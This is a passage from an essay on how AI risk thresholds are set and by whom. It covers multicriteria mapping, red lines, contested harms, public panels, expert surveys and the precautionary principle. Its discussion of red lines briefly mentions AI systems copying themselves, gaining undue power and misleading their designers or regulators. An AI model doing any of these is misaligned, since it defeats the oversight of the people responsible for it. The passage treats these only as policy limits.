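Each assessor prefers a different option, but all of them accept blocking political uses if the limit is 0.1. The company can therefore choose that option without settling whether covert persuasion is a harm. Someone who compared only releasing the model and holding it back would have missed this option.

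The RAND team that scored long-term strategies on several measures of success used much the same method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related idea from a workshop of 22 experts. Two risk models may give very different figures for yearly damage even when the same safeguard would help most under both. The paper suggests that such agreement may matter more to a decision than the accuracy of either figure. It discusses models with different factual assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to models that assign different severities to harms.

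The method can fail to find an option that everybody accepts. It also tests only the harms the analyst has listed. This table has no column for layoffs, so no set of weights would reveal an objection to them.

### Multicriteria mapping

Stirling developed a method that lets participants choose the options and the harms themselves. *Multicriteria Mapping*, a project page from the STEPS Centre, which he co-directed, dates the method to 1997 and its public software to 2014. A researcher interviews each participant separately. The participant decides which options to compare and which criteria to judge them by, then scores every option on every criterion twice, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones. Finally, the participant weights each criterion.

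A computer combines the scores and weights into a range for each option. A wide range means the participant is unsure how well the option would perform. The participant can change the weights, see how the ranges change and revise the answers. The researcher then sets the participants' results side by side without averaging them, so a reader can see which option each participant ranks first and on which assumptions.

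Stirling and Mayer reported the first full trial in *Rethinking risk* (1999) and later in a journal article, *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001). The trial dealt with genetically modified oilseed rape in Britain, at the height of the conflict over it. Twelve people from government, universities, industry and campaign groups took part.

To make the answers comparable, the researchers gave everyone the same six options: organic farming, integrated pest management (which combines several methods to limit pesticide use), conventional intensive farming, and the GM crop under three regulatory policies. Participants added 18 options of their own and named 117 criteria. Official assessments did not cover any participant's full list of criteria, even for participants from government and industry.

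Participants with a wide range of views scored organic farming above the GM options on environmental criteria. It also tended to score best overall, though not everyone agreed. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, the government's favoured policy at the time, to legal ones. Participants were also closer together than the public argument suggested. One industry participant scored organic farming as high as any GM option, and the scores of one opponent of GM crops implied that some GM options at their best might match some of the alternatives at their worst.

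Stirling and Mayer also found that the rankings differed mostly because people disagreed over which issues to include, how to frame them and how to measure performance. The weights explained only part of the difference, and technical uncertainty was not the main reason. An analyst who repeated one official assessment with twelve sets of weights would therefore have missed much of the disagreement.

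Twelve hand-picked specialists cannot speak for the public, so the good results for organic farming show only what they thought. Readers might also question the trial's independence, because the food company Unilever paid for it and Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group with concerns about genetic modification. A panel of groups with widely differing views oversaw the work, which gives some protection against bias in either direction.

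A deeper limitation is that the scoring assumes a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. Someone who considers an option wrong in principle cannot express that objection as a low score and can only exclude the option. The family facing removal for a reservoir, for example, could only refuse to consider the dam.

The trial took two researchers about six months of work, spread over 15 months. An AI company could not repeat that for every release, but it could map a whole class of models once and update the map when somebody proposed a new option or identified a new harm. The map would show the disagreements without resolving them, so the company would still have to make a decision.

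### Red lines

People who disagree about whether persuasion and job losses count as harm may still agree that mass death does. In the example, if the probability of an attack rose above 0.001, A's total for release would also exceed the limit. All three assessors would then reject release without having to settle the argument about persuasion.

Campaigners for AI red lines try to find this kind of overlap. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "red line" to mean a level of capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines. They wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or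 consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

A later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has attracted signatories from around the world. Jackson and colleagues place such efforts in the tradition of treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties show that governments with very different values can agree on a ban. The AI proposals do not yet have the same legal force.

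Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "seriously" also leave room for some of the same disagreement. If an AI agent rents extra computers to finish a task, one engineer may consider it routine while another considers it an undue gain in power. People must also agree on how likely a model's abilities are to lead to harm, because these lines concern what a model can do and not what happens afterwards. Someone who fears a catastrophe as much as anyone may still reject the line on self-copying because he thinks such a system would be easy to contain.

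Red lines also don't cover contested harms. A rule that bans only what everyone rejects would ban none of the three options in the table, while a rule that allows only what everyone accepts would allow just one. A company could respect every red line and still release the model over the objections of B and C.

### Deciding contested harms separately

Another approach is to use the main threshold only for harms that everybody recognises and to decide about disputed harms through a separate process. The EU did this when it let national governments refuse GM crops for reasons other than safety. Testing whether a particular use of a chemical is essential works in a similar way. For AI, a safety regulator could set limits for weapons and cyberattacks while a legislature decides whether chatbots may argue for political causes.

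Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) think in *Risk Tiers* that developers should estimate probability and severity in numbers where they can. They would treat damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment differently because it seems inherently hard to quantify. They think setting levels for such harms requires public deliberation as well as better science.

Researchers at Berkeley prefer to keep the harms on one list. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The advantage is that the same power to stop a release would apply to all eight.

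That advantage matters because a separate decision can easily become a weaker one. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main framework, it relied on usage rules and investigations, which mostly apply after release. A country can also keep a crop out of its fields more easily than it can keep a model off its citizens' phones. A separate process is therefore a real alternative only if whoever runs it can restrict the product and has to decide before release.

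### Public deliberation and legislation

In a typical public panel, organisers choose a varied group of citizens, who hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question for several days and make recommendations. The panel can be useful without reaching a consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the orderly pattern that Black studied, in which majority voting works. The participants may still want different things, but they come to see the options as lying on the same line, as C did when she stopped ranking blocking last.

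A panel's achievements depend heavily on the questions its organisers ask. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, a repost of a 2004 article, contrasts "Is this safe?" with "What would be safest?", which brings in alternatives that the first question leaves out. It also points to Britain's 2003 public debate on GM crops, which raised serious concerns about how little anyone had examined the reasons for growing the crops at all. If a company convenes a panel after choosing the list of harms, the panel can discuss how strict to be but may never hear about what the company left out.

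A panel also has no authority over people who did not take part. Legislators have that authority, and voters can remove them, so democracies usually legislate to settle questions that calculation can't answer. The resulting law may still reflect bargaining more than anyone's considered view, as California's definition of catastrophic risk probably does. A majority may also accept a harm because it falls on other people.

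### Who should set the thresholds for AI?

Companies still make most of these decisions. In 2025, Newman and colleagues wrote that prominent AI companies had largely defined the thresholds, and Caputo and colleagues wrote that governments were leaving the important political question of who sets them to the companies. California and New York have since defined catastrophe in law, but they let developers decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

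Few of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in September and October 2024 wanted companies alone to set thresholds. Of the 379 specialists invited, 166 took part, but only about 127 answered the questions on this topic. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
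| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts also rated whose input the decision-makers should seek. Researchers came first at 1.43, followed by companies at 1.12, the people most affected at 1.04 and the general public at 0.66. Some participants worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to be cautious about the public's estimates of how likely an attack is, but not to discount its views on whether losing a job is a harm. None of the survey's 13 main questions asked which outcomes should count as harm, so the ratings may mostly reflect the experts' views on technical matters.

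Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation, in which 45 people commented, nearly all through a website. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. People who choose to comment on a policy website are not a representative sample, so neither part of the study shows what the wider public wants.

Developers know their models best, employ many of the people who study AI safety, and can change a threshold within weeks. This qualifies them to estimate what a model can do, but it doesn't make them better judges of how bad a stolen referendum would be, and they profit from judging harms leniently. The surveyed experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

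A regulator can hold every company to the same definition of harm. It can also consider the companies' combined risk, which matters because, as Caputo and colleagues observe, society is accepting risk from all of them at once. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug manufacturers have long had to satisfy independent bodies about safety rather than judge it themselves. But a regulator's scientists have no special authority over values, and regulators face pressure too. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that the UN's climate panel, which works by consensus, had been vulnerable to governments that wanted cautious estimates.

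Courts can help people whose harm doesn't show up in an average, such as a qualified woman whom a hiring model rejects because of her sex. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons. But courts usually act after the harm, and only if somebody can afford to sue. They also have to apply definitions that legislators wrote, so they are better at correcting a threshold's effects on individuals than at setting one for everybody.

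The argument for letting the public help decide what counts as harm is that its members bear the risk and have no expert to defer to on what matters. It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Legislators, after hearing from public panels, would decide which harms count and roughly how much. Developers would estimate the risks, and independent evaluators would check the estimates, as some already do for Anthropic's Risk Reports. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both work for a developer and audit it. The mixed panels that the surveyed experts favoured could do some of this work, but a company with a vote on severity would still be helping to judge its own product.

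### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids every option. In his view, people think it gives them guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes.

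For example, B's totals are 1.01 for releasing the model and 0.90 for withholding it, both above the limit of 0.1. If these were the company's only options, a rule against exceeding the limit would forbid both.

Stirling replies that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and is a reason to compare more of them. It also need not lead to a ban, since a government can instead require licences, monitoring, labels or compensation. He describes precaution as steering innovation, because restricting one technology helps another, as when limits on nuclear power help renewable energy. In the example, a wider search would find the option of blocking political uses, which B accepts.

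This answers the charge of paralysis, but once every option gets the same scrutiny, the principle no longer favours caution by itself. Sometimes there will be no third option, and B will have to choose between 1.01 and 0.90 based on how bad he thinks covert persuasion and delayed research are. This is consistent with Stirling's view of precaution as a way of investigating a decision, not a rule for making it. But politicians who cite the principle as if it settled an argument are open to Sunstein's criticism. Stirling himself calls it illegitimate to apply precaution to a new technology while exempting business as usual.

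### Vetoes and delay

Inviting more people to say what counts as harm can also slow a decision. Jackson and colleagues report that broad participation may make a process more legitimate, but can make consensus harder to reach and give people opportunities to apply strategic pressure. Europe's freeze on new GM crops lasted for years. A company that has to wait may lose its market to a less careful rival.

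Exaggeration is most dangerous when every participant must approve, because any one of them can then block a decision by overstating how much it would harm them. If B raised his severity for covert persuasion from 5 to 1,000, blocking political uses would add 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, to his total, a hundred times the limit. He could then stop a compromise that he had been willing to accept.

Opening up the discussion doesn't require such a rule. Participants in a mapping exercise don't have to agree, and a legislature can consider their disagreements and then vote by a fixed date. The options should also include delay and list its harms, as the table does. People who lose the vote may not be satisfied, but they will be able to see which of their concerns the majority rejected. They would know less if a company had left the harm off its list.

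### Calling one kind of dispute the other

People can also gain by misdescribing what they disagree about. A company that doesn't regard covert persuasion as harm might say the evidence is still too uncertain to justify a rule. This sounds more reasonable than saying it doesn't care, and the company can keep asking for studies indefinitely. A campaign group whose forecast of mass persuasion turned out wrong might do the reverse and say its objection had always been one of principle, so that no evidence would count against it.

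Stirling acknowledges that all sides present their own values as neutral science, and that governments sometimes cite precaution when they want to protect an industry from foreign competition. He adds that established interests are usually best placed to get their framing accepted. The law can also encourage people to present values as science, as EU rules did when they accepted only safety reasons for banning a GM crop.

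One remedy is to let people give their real reasons, as the EU later did. Another is to apply the fixed-probability test in public before the evidence arrives. A regulator could ask the company what it would do if covert persuasion were certain, and ask the campaigners what they would do if it were impossible. A company that would still release the model disagrees with its critics about how harmful covert persuasion is, even if it attributes the dispute to uncertainty. Campaigners who would still object must be worried about something else, and should say what it is.

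Either side could lie, but a published answer is awkward to abandon. Suppose the company says in March that it would block political uses if an experiment found that covert persuasion shifted votes by more than five points. If researchers find an eight-point shift in June, the company must either block those uses or explain why the evidence it asked for no longer matters.
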